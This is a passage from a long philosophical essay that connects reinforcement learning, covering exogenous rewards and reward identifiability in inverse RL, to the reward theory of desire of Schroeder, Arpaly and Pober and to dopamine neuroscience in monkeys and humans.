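To test the idea, learners first collected experience with the full reward. An algorithm then searched for parts of the state whose next value, given their present value, had almost no correlation with the action or the rest of the state. It used these parts to predict the reward, subtracted the prediction from the actual reward, and trained the learner on the difference. In a simulated phone network built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells, learners with this reduced reward reached their final performance in 165 steps. By then, a learner with the full reward had made 73 percent of that improvement, and it took another 90 steps to catch up.

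Dietterich and colleagues also designed an artificial problem that violates their condition. As they predicted, a learner that received only the true endogenous reward learned more slowly on it than one that received the full reward. But the learners that had to discover the split between endogenous and exogenous reward learned about as fast as the one with the full reward, apparently because they found exogenous variation the experimenters hadn't known about. These experiments measure learning speed, not desire. Still, a phone network program that has learned its job well will choose the same settings whether or not its designers removed the exogenous reward, so no one can tell from its finished policy whether they did.

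Some models don't allow for rewards of this kind. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) assumes that exogenous parts of the state have no influence on the reward. In its example, birds flying overhead are irrelevant to someone finding the way along a forest trail. That is reasonable for navigation, but the assumption fails for a walker who enjoys watching the birds. The paper also notes that data may not determine which parts of the state an agent can influence. If an action has only a tiny effect on something, an agent may need an impractical amount of experience to tell that effect from none. For example, the gardener's experience can't rule out that filling her kettle makes rain very slightly more likely.

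### Sunshine and a lever

Suppose two agents each have a lever that pays 1 when they press it. The sun shines on a random half of days whatever they do. A sunny day is worth +10 to one agent, the sun-lover, and −10 to the other, the sun-hater. Their total rewards are:

| | Sunny, press | Sunny, don't press | Cloudy, press | Cloudy, don't press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun-lover** | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
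| **Sun-hater** | −9 | −10 | 1 | 0 |

Pressing the lever is better than not pressing it by exactly 1 in every case. The best policy for both agents is to press it every day, so once they have learned this, nobody can tell from their choices which of them likes the sun.

Their value functions differ, however. If we count only the present day, a sunny morning has a value of 11 for the sun-lover and −9 for the sun-hater. If a red sky always appears the evening before a sunny day, temporal-difference learning will give the red sky a high value in the sun-lover and a low value in the sun-hater, although neither can affect the sun. An engineer can read these values from a program's memory, but for an animal or a person we would need other evidence, such as facial expressions or brain activity.

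The agents' behaviour may also differ while they are still learning. Suppose they use Williams's rule with a baseline of 0 and start out pressing on half of the days. Each sunny day then moves an agent's logit by about 0.5, towards the action it took if it is the sun-lover and away from that action if it is the sun-hater. An observer who saw sunny days strengthen accidental habits in one agent and weaken them in the other could work out which was which. On the history reading, sunshine would then correctly count as a goal of the sun-lover. On Chandler's formula it would not, just as food did not count as a goal of the circling pigeon. This evidence would disappear if a learner could predict the sunshine well enough to include it in its baseline.

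Sunshine also makes the lever harder to learn about. The reward for a sunny day is so large that the variance of each agent's daily reward is 25, even if it presses every day. Dietterich and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to calculate how many trials are enough to estimate an average. By this bound, 25 / (0.05 × 0.5²) = 2,000 days of pressing are enough to give an agent at least a 95 percent chance of estimating the average reward for pressing to within 0.5. If we remove the sunshine from its reward, one press is enough.

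### When the weather does affect a choice

An agent can't affect the rain any more than it could affect the sunshine, but rain changes how much an action is worth. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives a reward of −1 and getting wet gives −5. The best policy is then to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in five.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) studies decisions, such as those in managing resources, where inputs the agent can't influence help determine both what its action leads to and how much reward the action earns. The agent knows how outcomes and rewards are determined, and lacks only the probabilities of the inputs. Such inputs can be the main thing an agent has to learn about. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) bounded how much reward a learner loses before it has learned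 to act well. Only the number of exogenous states matters in the leading terms of their bounds, and they proved that no method can avoid this dependence.

The umbrella example fits the decomposition because r_end may depend on the weather as well as on the action. The gardener's choice depends on the difference between being out in the rain with an umbrella and being out without one. If she loves rain for its own sake, so that every rainy day is worth an extra 10 to her, she will still carry her umbrella on the same days as a woman who hates everything about rain. We can infer from her umbrella that she wants to stay dry, but not whether she wants it to rain.

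Wet flower beds are different because she can also get them with a hose. Suppose wet beds are worth 10 to her and the effort of watering takes away 1. She should then water them unless the chance of rain is above 90 percent, and her choices over many evenings will show that she wants the beds wet. If rain falls before she gets up, it brings her something her behaviour has already shown she wants. The difficult case is someone who wants the rain itself, because that preference has no effect on what she does.

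It is hard to say how common a purely exogenous part of reward is, and Trimponias and Dietterich acknowledge that it is unclear how often rewards in practice are additive in the way their proof requires. The line between what an agent controls and what it doesn't also depends partly on how we describe the situation. Suppose the gardener's tap works on nine evenings out of ten. We can say that turning it produces water with a probability of 0.9, or that an event outside her control settles each evening whether the pipes have pressure, and the tap then works or fails with certainty. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that we can redescribe any discrete decision process in this second way. Most of what people achieve therefore depends partly on events they didn't control. This doesn't make the fulfilment passive, because turning the tap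 still makes a difference.

### Adding a switch

Now suppose an engineer gives both agents a switch that controls the sun. What they do next depends on what they have stored.

An agent that plans has a model of how the world works and a record of what each state is worth to it. Once its model includes the switch, it can calculate the best action. At the first opportunity, the sun-lover turns the sun on and the sun-hater leaves it off, though neither has ever been rewarded for using a switch.

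An agent that must relearn has only its policy and a rule for changing it. Suppose it starts by turning the switch on half the time, with α at 0.1, a baseline of 0 and no lever. The sun-lover and the sun-hater behave identically until one of them tries the switch. The first time the sun-lover turns it on, the reward of 10 raises the logit for that action by 0.5, so the probability of turning it on again rises to about 62 percent. The sun-hater's first try lowers that probability to about 38 percent. Leaving the switch off gives a reward of 0 and changes neither agent's policy.

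A value function can speed up this relearning. Suppose the switch turns the evening sky red and brings out the sun the next day. A sun-lover that learned to value red skies when it could not affect the sun gets a positive learning signal that same evening. This signal can strengthen its use of the switch before any sunshine arrives.

This fits the disposition reading in one respect. What the agents learn to do with the switch follows from rewards they had before they got it, so the switch reveals an existing preference. But a planner that knows precisely what the switch does turns the sun on with certainty from the beginning, so the sunshine has no tendency left to strengthen. Read literally, the definition then implies that sunshine is not the planner's goal. A defender would have to ask what sunshine would strengthen in a planner that didn't already know about the switch, which means removing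 some of its knowledge as well as giving it a new power.

A stroke patient who can still blink resembles the agents with a new switch. The learner in the bell-and-juice example is more like Wendy, the Weather Watcher. It has no policy, so it couldn't use a switch alone. A programmer would have to add a policy and a rule for changing it based on the learning signal. The new program would learn to seek juice if the programmer put a plus sign in that rule, and to avoid juice if the programmer put a minus sign there. The learner's earlier predictions give no reason to choose either sign, so the result would depend on the design, as it did with Wendy's new body.

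### Which rewards behaviour can identify

The same difficulty arises in a general form when engineers want a machine to learn people's preferences by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible even after unlimited observation.

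Suppose first that the agent always acts optimally and sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. A reward function R₂ then fits its behaviour if and only if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that:

average of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions the agent takes

The numbers Ψ act as the value function for R₂. The condition requires the agent's actual choices to be better under R₂ than all its other options.

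If the agent has only one action in every state, there are no other actions to compare, so the condition requires only the equality. Setting Ψ to the value function that R₂ produces always satisfies it, so every reward function fits. Such an agent behaves the same way whether it loves or hates sunshine. Rewards also cannot change its behaviour, even by accident, because its one action always has a probability of 1, which makes the gradient in Williams's rule zero.

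Even if the sun-lover and the sun-hater sometimes make mistakes, we can't tell them apart by how often they do. Skalse and colleagues consider a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which makes small mistakes more often than serious ones, so its mistakes reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another. At one natural setting, both the sun-lover and the sun-hater press their levers on about 73 percent of days, because pressing is worth 1 more to each of them in any weather.

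This follows from a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves the reward function open to exactly two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Together these can hide any exogenous reward r_exo(x). If we set Φ to −V_exo, the average amount that potential shaping adds is:

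V_exo(x) − γ × average of V_exo(x′) = r_exo(x)

The other kind of change then makes the amount equal to r_exo(x) every time, not just on average. So we can add a love or hatred of sunshine of any strength without changing any choice probability.

The same freedom makes it dangerous to predict what an agent will do with a new switch. Suppose sun and cloud are equally likely tomorrow whatever the agent does. A reward of +10 for sun and −10 for cloud then averages zero, the same as no reward, so the agent's behaviour is no evidence of which it has. Once a switch can make sunshine certain, the two call for different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that if an observer infers rewards in one environment and the effects of actions then change, the inferred rewards can imply anything at all about the affected actions. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the state an action leads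 to, as it does in this example. Observing the agent in several environments, for instance by installing a switch, can reduce the uncertainty.

Comparisons between experiences can reveal much more about a reward than choices between actions. Skalse and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly judges which of two stretches of experience was better, making more mistakes when the two are nearly equal. With unlimited comparisons, including some of very short stretches, an observer could work out the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. The observer could tell the sun-lover from the sun-hater by asking each to compare a sunny day with a cloudy one, even though neither controls the sun. Skalse and colleagues caution that such an exact result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes. It also depends on the agent being able to answer, which an agent with only one action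 could not do, because answering would be a second action.

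## The reward theory of desire, 2004 to 2024

A program that forecasts rain can use the same learning rule as an animal that loves rain, so anyone who defines goals by a learning signal has to say which learning signals determine goals. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder tried to do this in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), where he argued that of desire's three faces, action, pleasure and reward, only reward is essential to it. *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Arpaly and Schroeder, builds an account of virtue and moral responsibility on this theory. It treats desires as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to.

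### A definition without behaviour

In a guest blog post, *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, writing as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, quotes the first book's definition of a desire as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal". A representational capacity is an ability to register that something is so, as the gardener does when she sees rain or hears it on the roof.

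The definition in the second book, which the blog post *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018) quotes at length, covers intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. To have such a desire about an outcome P is "to constitute P as a reward or a punishment". The agent wants P if it constitutes P as a reward, and is averse to P if it constitutes P as a punishment. Constituting P as a reward means that the agent's reward system responds to representations of P in a way that directly makes a positive learning signal more likely. It is not an act or a judgement.

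Pober retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step backward. His partner smiles and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward, and Juan becomes more likely to step back when he sees his partner approach. He probably doesn't want the smile for its own sake. Pober suggests that he intrinsically wants his partner's approval, which the smile signifies.

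Arpaly and Schroeder describe the learning in terms that don't require the person to move. One mental state causes another, and then the brain releases a signal that the person is unaware of. A positive signal makes the first state more likely to cause the second in future, a negative signal makes it less likely, and a neutral signal leaves the connection unchanged. Juan's case looks like ordinary reinforcement because his second state produces a step, but in somebody else it could be a thought or a shift of attention.

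In Schroeder's view, the gardener's desire for rain consists in her being organised so that representations of rain, *if* they occur, will contribute to reward signals. The desire is distinct from the signal, since she still wants rain while she is asleep and no signal is occurring. Pober compares this to a light bulb that is wired to a switch whether or not anyone flips it. This "if" requires us to imagine much less than the one in the disposition reading does, because she only has to notice rain, not make it.

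### Why learning and not action

Schroeder treats the word "desire" like the word "water". People recognised water by its wetness and clarity before they knew it was H₂O, but being H₂O is what makes it water. Similarly, people recognise desires by their effects on action, feeling and thought. Schroeder looked for whatever in the brain has these effects and concluded that it is a single structure, the reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine. In his view, the system's output is a form of learning, and its influence on pleasure and action is a further effect. If "desire" names a natural kind, a category that science discovers rather than stipulates, then desires are the states that drive this learning.

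Arpaly and Schroeder support the claim about a single structure by citing the most severe cases of Parkinson's disease, in which the reward system is greatly impaired. If another system could drive action or produce joy on its own, its effects should be visible in these patients, but Arpaly and Schroeder say that no such system has been found.

One can accept this method and still reach a different conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that the same dopamine activity *is* pleasure, and that desires are therefore episodes of pleasure. Schroeder can reply that some drugs cause pleasure independently of the reward system, and that rats deprived of the system still seem to enjoy tastes. This evidence counts against Morillo's view, but it doesn't support a learning account of desire over a motivational one. A philosopher who thinks desire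 is essentially motivation could say that the reward system moves us to act and that learning is a side effect.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Schroeder's first book also doubts that the brain is arranged so simply. Pleasure and action may depend on loops in which signals return to where they started, in which case no structure would be upstream of the rest. The natural-kind argument requires such a structure, because otherwise there is no single thing for "desire" to name.

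### The five cases again

On the reward theory, the lucky gardener wanted her flower beds wet if seeing them wet contributes to a positive learning signal, regardless of what she would have done with the hose. The same test applies to the woman who has had a stroke, provided that it spared her reward system, and it covers her new desire to see the magnolia flower as well as her old desires. Her daughter has never moved, but she has a working reward system and can therefore want rain too. Whether the Weather Watchers have desires about the weather depends on whether their perceptions of it feed a learning signal, which Strawson doesn't say.

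The woman who wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does is no longer a puzzle. We couldn't imagine without contradiction that her behaviour led to such a decision, but now we need only imagine her finding out about it. Even someone who wants pi to be rational could have a positive signal if a clever but faulty proof convinced her that it was. The desire never to have been born is harder to explain, since it is hard to see how anyone could be convinced that it had come true.

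That last case shows a problem with the definition. Daydreaming about rain represents rain just as seeing it does, but it is not the same as rain arriving. In Tan's more careful version, the signal must follow when the agent represents P *as obtaining*.

People usually want rain for the sake of something else, as the gardener wants it for her flowers. Arpaly and Schroeder explain such desires as products of intrinsic desires and beliefs. Perhaps she intrinsically wants the garden to thrive and believes that rain will help. Unlike Whyte's theory, theirs doesn't require her to be disposed to do anything about the rain.

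The Notre Dame reviewer reports that Schroeder treats even the desire for food as instrumental, because it varies with appetite. On this account, a hungry person intrinsically wants blood sugar and similar quantities to stay near their set points. The reviewer objects that this is surely not all a hungry child wants when reaching for a bread roll. The account would also imply that if a paralysed man was hoping for soup and received a glucose drip instead, he got everything he wanted for its own sake.

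The theory handles unnoticed outcomes well. Schroeder holds that a desire gets its content from the perceptual or cognitive capacities it involves. If the representation that feeds Prema's learning signal is of real cherries, she wants real cherries. Imitations trigger the signal because she mistakes them for real ones, and the cherries in her handbag fulfil her desire although she never finds them.

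This solution gives up one of the original attractions of defining goals by reinforcement. Dretske and Whyte hoped that learning would explain how a brain state comes to be about cherries. Schroeder's definition assumes that some state already represents cherries, so it needs a separate theory of representation. That theory can't explain representation in terms of successful action, as success semantics does, because the paralysed daughter would then again be unable to represent rain, and so unable to want it.

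A definition of desire based on reward can easily end up depending on behaviour. Mtshali (2018), in *On The Nature and Rationality of Desire*, objects that action-based theories exclude a picnicker's desire for the rain to stop. But Mtshali defines what an organism desires as whatever results in reward, the release of dopamine and repetition of the rewarding action. The picnicker did not stop the rain, so there is no rewarding action to repeat, and Mtshali's definition excludes the same desire.

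### Is it still desire?

On Schroeder's theory, a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel could have desires, as long as it can represent things and learn from them in the right way. Schroeder wrote the Stanford entry himself, as his *Curriculum Vitae* records, and he concedes there that this is likely to seem outlandish. He ranks learning-based theories as having the least initial credibility of all the theories the entry considers, because nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward learning. For versions of the objection, he cites Michael Bratman's work from 1990, Brook's *Desire, Reward, Feeling* (2006) and a commentary that Noa Latham published in the same year.

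The defence is that a kind's familiar features need not define it. Muddy water is neither clear nor fit to drink, but it is still water. *The Reward System Theory of Desire* makes the point with lightning, which causes thunder. Perhaps the two always occur together in our atmosphere, but silent lightning would still be lightning. If action and pleasure are likewise effects of desire that don't define it, a creature could have desires and lack both.

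Sinhababu grants Schroeder his claims about the human brain but argues that the definition still fails. He imagines a species, the Unconditionable, who are born able to do everything we have to learn. Reward signals can't strengthen or weaken their mental dispositions, but the Unconditionable have a state that moves them to do whatever they believe will bring about some outcome B. They are disappointed when they fail to get B and happy when they succeed. It seems perverse to deny that they want B.

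His other imaginary species, the Creatures of Habit, have reward systems like ours, but their only behavior is unintentional tics. If a tic happens to come just before something they represent as a reward, they do it more often. But they never do anything because they believe it will lead to the reward. Schroeder's theory implies that they have desires, but Sinhababu thinks they have none.

The Unconditionable are more troubling for Schroeder. The Creatures of Habit resemble Skinner's pigeons as Skinner understood them, and few people would deny that a hungry pigeon wants food merely because it turns in circles. Denying that the Unconditionable have desires means ignoring everything that makes us attribute desires to one another. A commenter on Sinhababu's post compares this to a kind of chauvinism. If psychologists found that all humans commit the gambler's fallacy and then made the fallacy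 part of the definition of belief, a species that reasoned better than we do would count as having no beliefs.

Schroeder can answer that learning is essential to desire because it explains desire's other features, as H₂O explains the properties of water. On that view, the Unconditionable lack desires but have something that plays the same role, as another liquid might fill the lakes of a distant planet. Whether this is convincing depends on whether one already thinks of "desire" as a word like "water". Sinhababu doesn't, and he thinks that causing action and pleasure is part of what desire is.

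### What can change in someone who cannot move

If the signal doesn't strengthen behaviour, it must strengthen something else. Sinhababu gives the example of learning Braille. Most sighted people who run a finger over the dots in a lift can't feel exactly how they are arranged. Blind readers can, because telling the patterns apart correctly brought them words they wanted to understand, and perhaps praise from a teacher. They moved their fingers during the lessons, but the rewards improved their sense of touch rather than those movements.

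Tan describes an experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) in which rats did not have to respond to anything. They played the rats a tone and then electrically stimulated the dopamine-releasing region of the brain. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process sounds of that frequency better. When they blocked the dopamine receptors there, this did not happen. Rats can move, and stimulating a brain region is not the same as giving an animal something it wants, but the result suggests that a learning signal can strengthen a way of hearing without strengthening an action.

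Something similar could happen in the gardener's daughter. Suppose that a distant rumble draws her attention to the sky, and then it rains. A positive signal would make the next rumble more likely to draw her attention there. It could also strengthen the association between thunder and rain, or a train of thought that happened to be under way. Her attention didn't cause the rain, just as a pigeon's circling didn't bring the food, but Schroeder's definition doesn't require it to.

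This also suggests how to distinguish a reward signal from a forecaster's error. Arpaly and Schroeder's description of learning fits both, since a forecasting program's error can strengthen the connection between clouds and the expectation of rain. But the Notre Dame reviewer describes Schroeder's reward signal as general and widespread, affecting thought and habits of movement, whereas the forecaster's error corrects only its forecast. Nothing about the earlier learner that only predicted juice settled whether it would seek or avoid juice if a programmer gave it the power to act. By contrast, the daughter's learning already has a direction if rain strengthens whatever she was attending to or thinking about.

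Sinhababu explains a reward signal as one that can strengthen or weaken mental dispositions. A creature made only of fixed connections would have no reward signals in this sense, and so no desires, however elaborate its perceptions and feelings.

That is hard to believe of a temporary condition. If a drug stopped every connection in the gardener's brain from changing for an hour, she would surely still want rain during that hour. Schroeder could reply that her signals still have the power to change her and the drug only blocks it, just as defenders of the action-based theory say that sleep and paralysis only block the power to act. But this reply doesn't cover the Unconditionable, because their own nature prevents the change. They are a problem for Schroeder in the same way that the Weather Watchers are a problem for action-based theories. Schroeder's definition leaves out behaviour, so it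 no longer depends on what an agent would do if it could act, but it now depends on what would change in the agent if it could learn.

### Rewards that come as no surprise

A fully predicted reward produces no learning signal, which is a problem for the theory. Suppose it rains every afternoon in the monsoon, rain is worth 5 to the gardener, and her reward system predicts 5. The signal is then 5 − 5 = 0. If wanting rain meant having a positive signal when it rains, she would have stopped wanting it as soon as the weather became reliable.

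Arpaly and Schroeder's account of the *strength* of desires supplies an answer. A desire is strong if representing its object contributes a lot to the calculation of the overall signal. On a dry afternoon in the monsoon, the signal would be 0 − 5 = −5. The rain therefore raises the signal by 5, as it would if she had expected nothing. Likewise, a salary adds to a bank balance even when the month's bills cancel it out.

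This reply fits less well with their claim that something is a reward because it triggers a specific sort of learning, since a fully expected shower triggers none. So the definition has to rest on what the rain contributes to the calculation, not on the learning that results. On that definition, the monsoon gardener wants rain because it supplies a term in a subtraction, even though the result is zero every day.

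She can still want the rain once it is certain, just as a man who is certain that dinner will be ready at seven can want it badly at half past six. One might deny this by appealing to Döring and Eker's view that nobody can desire what they think is already the case. Lauria and Deonna call this the "death of desire" principle and count it among the dogmas about desire. But the principle doesn't apply here, because she expects the rain and doesn't think it is already falling.

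Pleasure is a further difficulty for Schroeder, who thinks it represents a rise in the satisfaction of one's desires above what one expected. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that he doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures, which fit this account badly. The monsoon gardener's pleasure should, on this account, fade as the rain becomes predictable, even though she wants the rain as much as ever. Many people enjoy their morning coffee without finding it better than they expected.

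### Marge's frog legs and Homer's chocolate bar

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks they have chosen the wrong state. The system keeps running estimates of received reward and expected reward. The original theory identifies desires with states of the received-reward estimate, while Pober identifies them with states of the expected-reward estimate. On his Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is to expect, through the reward system, that P will be rewarding.

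He introduces the difference with two examples. Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some so as not to upset her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

According to Pober, the original theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along, since they produced a positive signal as soon as she ate them. It also implies that Homer did not want the chocolate bar and hadn't wanted one since childhood. Both conclusions seem wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed the bar would provide it. Shojaeenejad says much the same about a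 woman who thinks she craves only real cherries. Pober accepts that this is a coherent account of their desires, but he thinks it leaves out the obvious ones, namely that Homer wanted that Milky Way and that Marge came to want frog legs only after she had tried them.

Marge and Homer also have different kinds of expectation. Marge's is a belief that she will hate the frog legs, while Homer's shows in his watering mouth. On Pober's theory, only the second kind, which the reward system computes, counts as desire. A dietitian can be intellectually certain that her patient will enjoy a meal without wanting to eat it herself.

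Pober says his theory doesn't depend on these intuitions. His main argument is about timing. Desires typically cause people to try to get things before they have them. The received-reward estimate responds to an object only once the organism has it, which is too late to explain the attempt. The expected-reward estimate rises as soon as something indicates that the object is coming, as when a trained monkey sees the light that signals juice. So the active desire that moves someone to act must belong to the expected-reward estimate. Since a standing desire is the organisation whose activation is the active desire, Pober concludes that it must belong there too.

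Arpaly and Schroeder might answer that a desire can cause action indirectly. Past rewards trained the expectations that now move Homer towards the shop, so what he found rewarding helps explain his walk even though his expectations are the more direct cause. Pober's argument also starts from the role of desire in producing action, and a Weather Watcher's desires produce no action. He can still apply his conclusion to such a creature, but only by reasoning as in the water example. We would first find out what desire is in animals that act, then look for the same thing in a creature that doesn't.

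The choice between the two estimates affects how much we should blame addicts. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that drugs make the reward system expect more reward than they deliver. On their view, this excess motivates addicts out of proportion to how much they want the drug, which makes them less blameworthy because we should judge people by their desires. If Pober is right that the expectations are the desires, the excess is more desire, and this excuse fails.

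### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered placing desires among the system's expectations but rejected the idea, because expectations are predictions, which are true or false, and desires are not. If the gardener wants rain and it stays dry, she hasn't made a mistake. They think the received-reward estimate avoids this problem because it can't be wrong, since whatever amount of reward it registers is the amount she is getting.

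Pober replies with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and what we should do with it. Suppose Pober both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, and he wakes to grey skies. He should give up the belief. He should act on the desire by using a weather-controlling machine if he has one, and otherwise be sad. Both states represent sunshine in Boston and differ only in how he should respond when it doesn't come. So a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as we don't treat it as we treat predictive beliefs.

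The example doesn't quite match the theory, however. On Pober's account, the prediction in a desire for sun is that sunshine will be *rewarding*, not that the sun will shine. Homer's desire for a Milky Way was fulfilled when he got one, but the prediction was false because the bar was no reward. If his desire and the prediction are one state, that state has separate conditions for being fulfilled and for being accurate. Pober could accept this, but then we can't tell from the prediction's accuracy whether Homer got what he wanted.

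In a more recent view, predictions about value are central, but reward is not the standard. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about a quantity called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. Similarly, light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance but is not the distance itself. Evidence can arrive without any effort by the recipient, so the paralysed daughter could learn as much about value from rain as her neighbour does from the water from a hose. But a reward signal could also be misleading, which is impossible if the signal determines what counts as a reward.

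### Creatures that have and have not met the cues

On Pober's full definition, a desire for P is the reward system's standing tendency to base a learning signal on cues that predict P. The cue and the outcome must actually be connected in the brain. The equations for learning without action showed that such connections can form without movement. If rain rewards the gardener's daughter and her expectations rise when clouds gather, both theories imply that she wants rain.

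The theories disagree about other passive creatures:

| | Original theory | Revised theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain rewards her, and she has learned that clouds predict it.** | She wants rain. | She wants rain. |
| **Rain would reward her, but she has never met a cue for it.** | She wants rain, if she can represent it. | She does not want rain yet. |
| **Clouds still raise her expectations, but rain no longer rewards her.** | She does not want rain. | She wants rain until the expectation fades. |

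The middle row is Marge's case without the fork. The revised verdict is attractive for Marge, because frog legs disgusted her and she had every chance to want them earlier. It is less attractive for a newborn that has never tasted anything sweet. If sugar would reward the newborn, one might well say it is already built to want sugar. Pober would say it is built to *start* wanting sugar after the first few tastes.

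The required connection is a matter of how the brain is now, so requiring it is not a return to the history reading. Swampman, the chance duplicate of an ordinary man, would have the same connections between cues and rewards as that man, and so the same desires, although he has never learned anything. Experience matters only because it is the usual way to get a brain with such connections.

The problem of the expected reward returns when the cue is predictable. If clouds gather at three every afternoon, the reward system will come to expect them too, and they will produce no signal when they appear. Pober can use the answer from Arpaly and Schroeder's account of strength. The clouds still contribute to the calculation because the signal would have been negative if the sky had stayed clear.

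Rewards that nothing predicts are harder for Pober to account for. Suppose that, as in Shojaeenejad's example, random brain stimulation gives a woman the taste of cherries, that this happens once or twice a week without warning, and that she can't move. She enjoys the taste every time and hopes it will come again. Her reward system has no cue to respond to, so on Pober's definition she doesn't want the taste. He counts the look of a fruit as a cue for its flavour, and perhaps the thought of cherries could be a cue too, or the first instant of the taste could be a cue for the rest. But a thought that comes to her at any hour doesn't predict when the taste will arrive, and if the first instant is enough, Marge's first bite should have counted as well.

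## What brains do with unearned rewards, and what paralysed patients show

Neuroscientists have put monkeys in much the same position as the imaginary woman who tastes cherries without warning. In *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, Schultz and Mirenowicz (1994) recorded from single dopamine neurons, the midbrain cells whose activity is the best-known candidate for the brain's learning signal. Two monkeys received drops of liquid, sometimes as a reward in a task and sometimes outside any task, without warning. About three quarters of the neurons fired a brief burst when liquid arrived outside a task, although the monkeys had done nothing to earn it.

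In the task, the monkeys had to move when they heard a sound. While the monkeys were learning, the same neurons responded to the liquid they earned. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the neurons responded to the sound instead. So these neurons could respond to liquid a monkey hadn't earned but not to liquid it had earned. Their response depended on whether the monkey could tell when the liquid was coming, as one would expect if the signal is reward received minus reward expected.

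Later recordings from two monkeys also fit that subtraction when its result is negative. Free juice activated 45 of 61 dopamine neurons. When a monkey chose the wrong picture in a task and got no juice, activity fell in 28 of 40 neurons at about the time the juice would have come.

*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports an experiment that varied the size of the free reward. Two monkeys received up to twelve different amounts of juice at unpredictable times, with no cue and no task. In the 37 neurons recorded, the later part of the response grew with the juice's utility, or how much it was worth to the monkey. Utility did not rise linearly with volume. This helps the signal reading, which has to distinguish a reward signal from the error of a program that forecasts rain, because a forecaster's error would depend on volume alone. But economists infer utility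 from choices, so this way of checking that a signal measures value can't be used on an animal that can't choose.

Dopamine neurons also respond to things that are not rewards. In *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli*, 30 of 33 neurons responded to unexpected juice, 18 to a large picture and 14 to a small one, although the pictures had no value to the monkeys. If anything that activates these neurons is a goal, the monkeys wanted to see the pictures. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, the neurons first react to almost any noticeable stimulus, and a fraction of a second later their response reflects reward value instead. A defender of the signal reading should therefore count only the later response as the learning signal.

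The firing of dopamine neurons is also only indirect evidence that dopamine reaches other parts of the brain. *Reward-Induced Phasic Dopamine Release in the Monkey Ventral Striatum and Putamen* reports measuring dopamine directly in the striatum, a region to which these neurons project. Juice that came without a cue released much more dopamine than the same juice after a cue that predicted it. The results in *Real-Time Dopamine Measurement in Awake Monkeys* were less consistent. Experimenters gave a monkey three unexpected squirts of juice in quick succession and detected dopamine in only 4 of 10 experiments. In two of those four, it appeared after every set of squirts, and in another it appeared after only one of four sets. The detected responses were small, so some others may have been too small to detect.

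The signal doesn't require an action, but the effort an action takes can change the signal's size. *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal* reports that dopamine neurons responded more strongly to a reward when monkeys had worked harder to get it. This complicates Arpaly and Schroeder's proposal that the strength of a desire depends on how much its object contributes to the signal, since a monkey probably doesn't want juice more just because it had to work for it.

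### Reward and earned reward in the striatum

The equations for learning from reward had one rule for predictions and another for actions. Computer scientists use the term "critic" for the part of a learner that predicts reward and "actor" for the part that chooses actions. In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (2004), O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues looked for a similar division in the human brain.

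People lay in a scanner and chose between two abstract pictures. One brought fruit juice 60 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. On other trials, a different pair of pictures brought a tasteless liquid with the same probabilities. Participants chose the picture more likely to bring juice nearly twice as often as the other, but showed no preference between the two pictures that brought the tasteless liquid.

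In a second version of the task, a computer made the choices and the participants only pressed a button to show which picture it had chosen. They could still learn how much juice to expect from each picture, but they could not influence whether they got it. O'Doherty and colleagues used a learning algorithm to calculate what the learning signal should be on each trial, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it.

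Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum matched the calculated signal in both versions. Activity in the front of the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal (upper) striatum, matched it only when participants chose for themselves. O'Doherty and colleagues also found this difference when they compared the two versions directly. They concluded that the ventral striatum works like a critic and the dorsal striatum like an actor.

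If they are right, part of the human reward system handles earned and unearned rewards in the same way, and the gardener's daughter could learn from rain even if her dorsal striatum never had an action to strengthen. Someone who holds the signal reading can treat that learning as the basis of her desire for rain, but someone who holds the disposition reading also needs a reason to think her dorsal striatum would learn if she could act.

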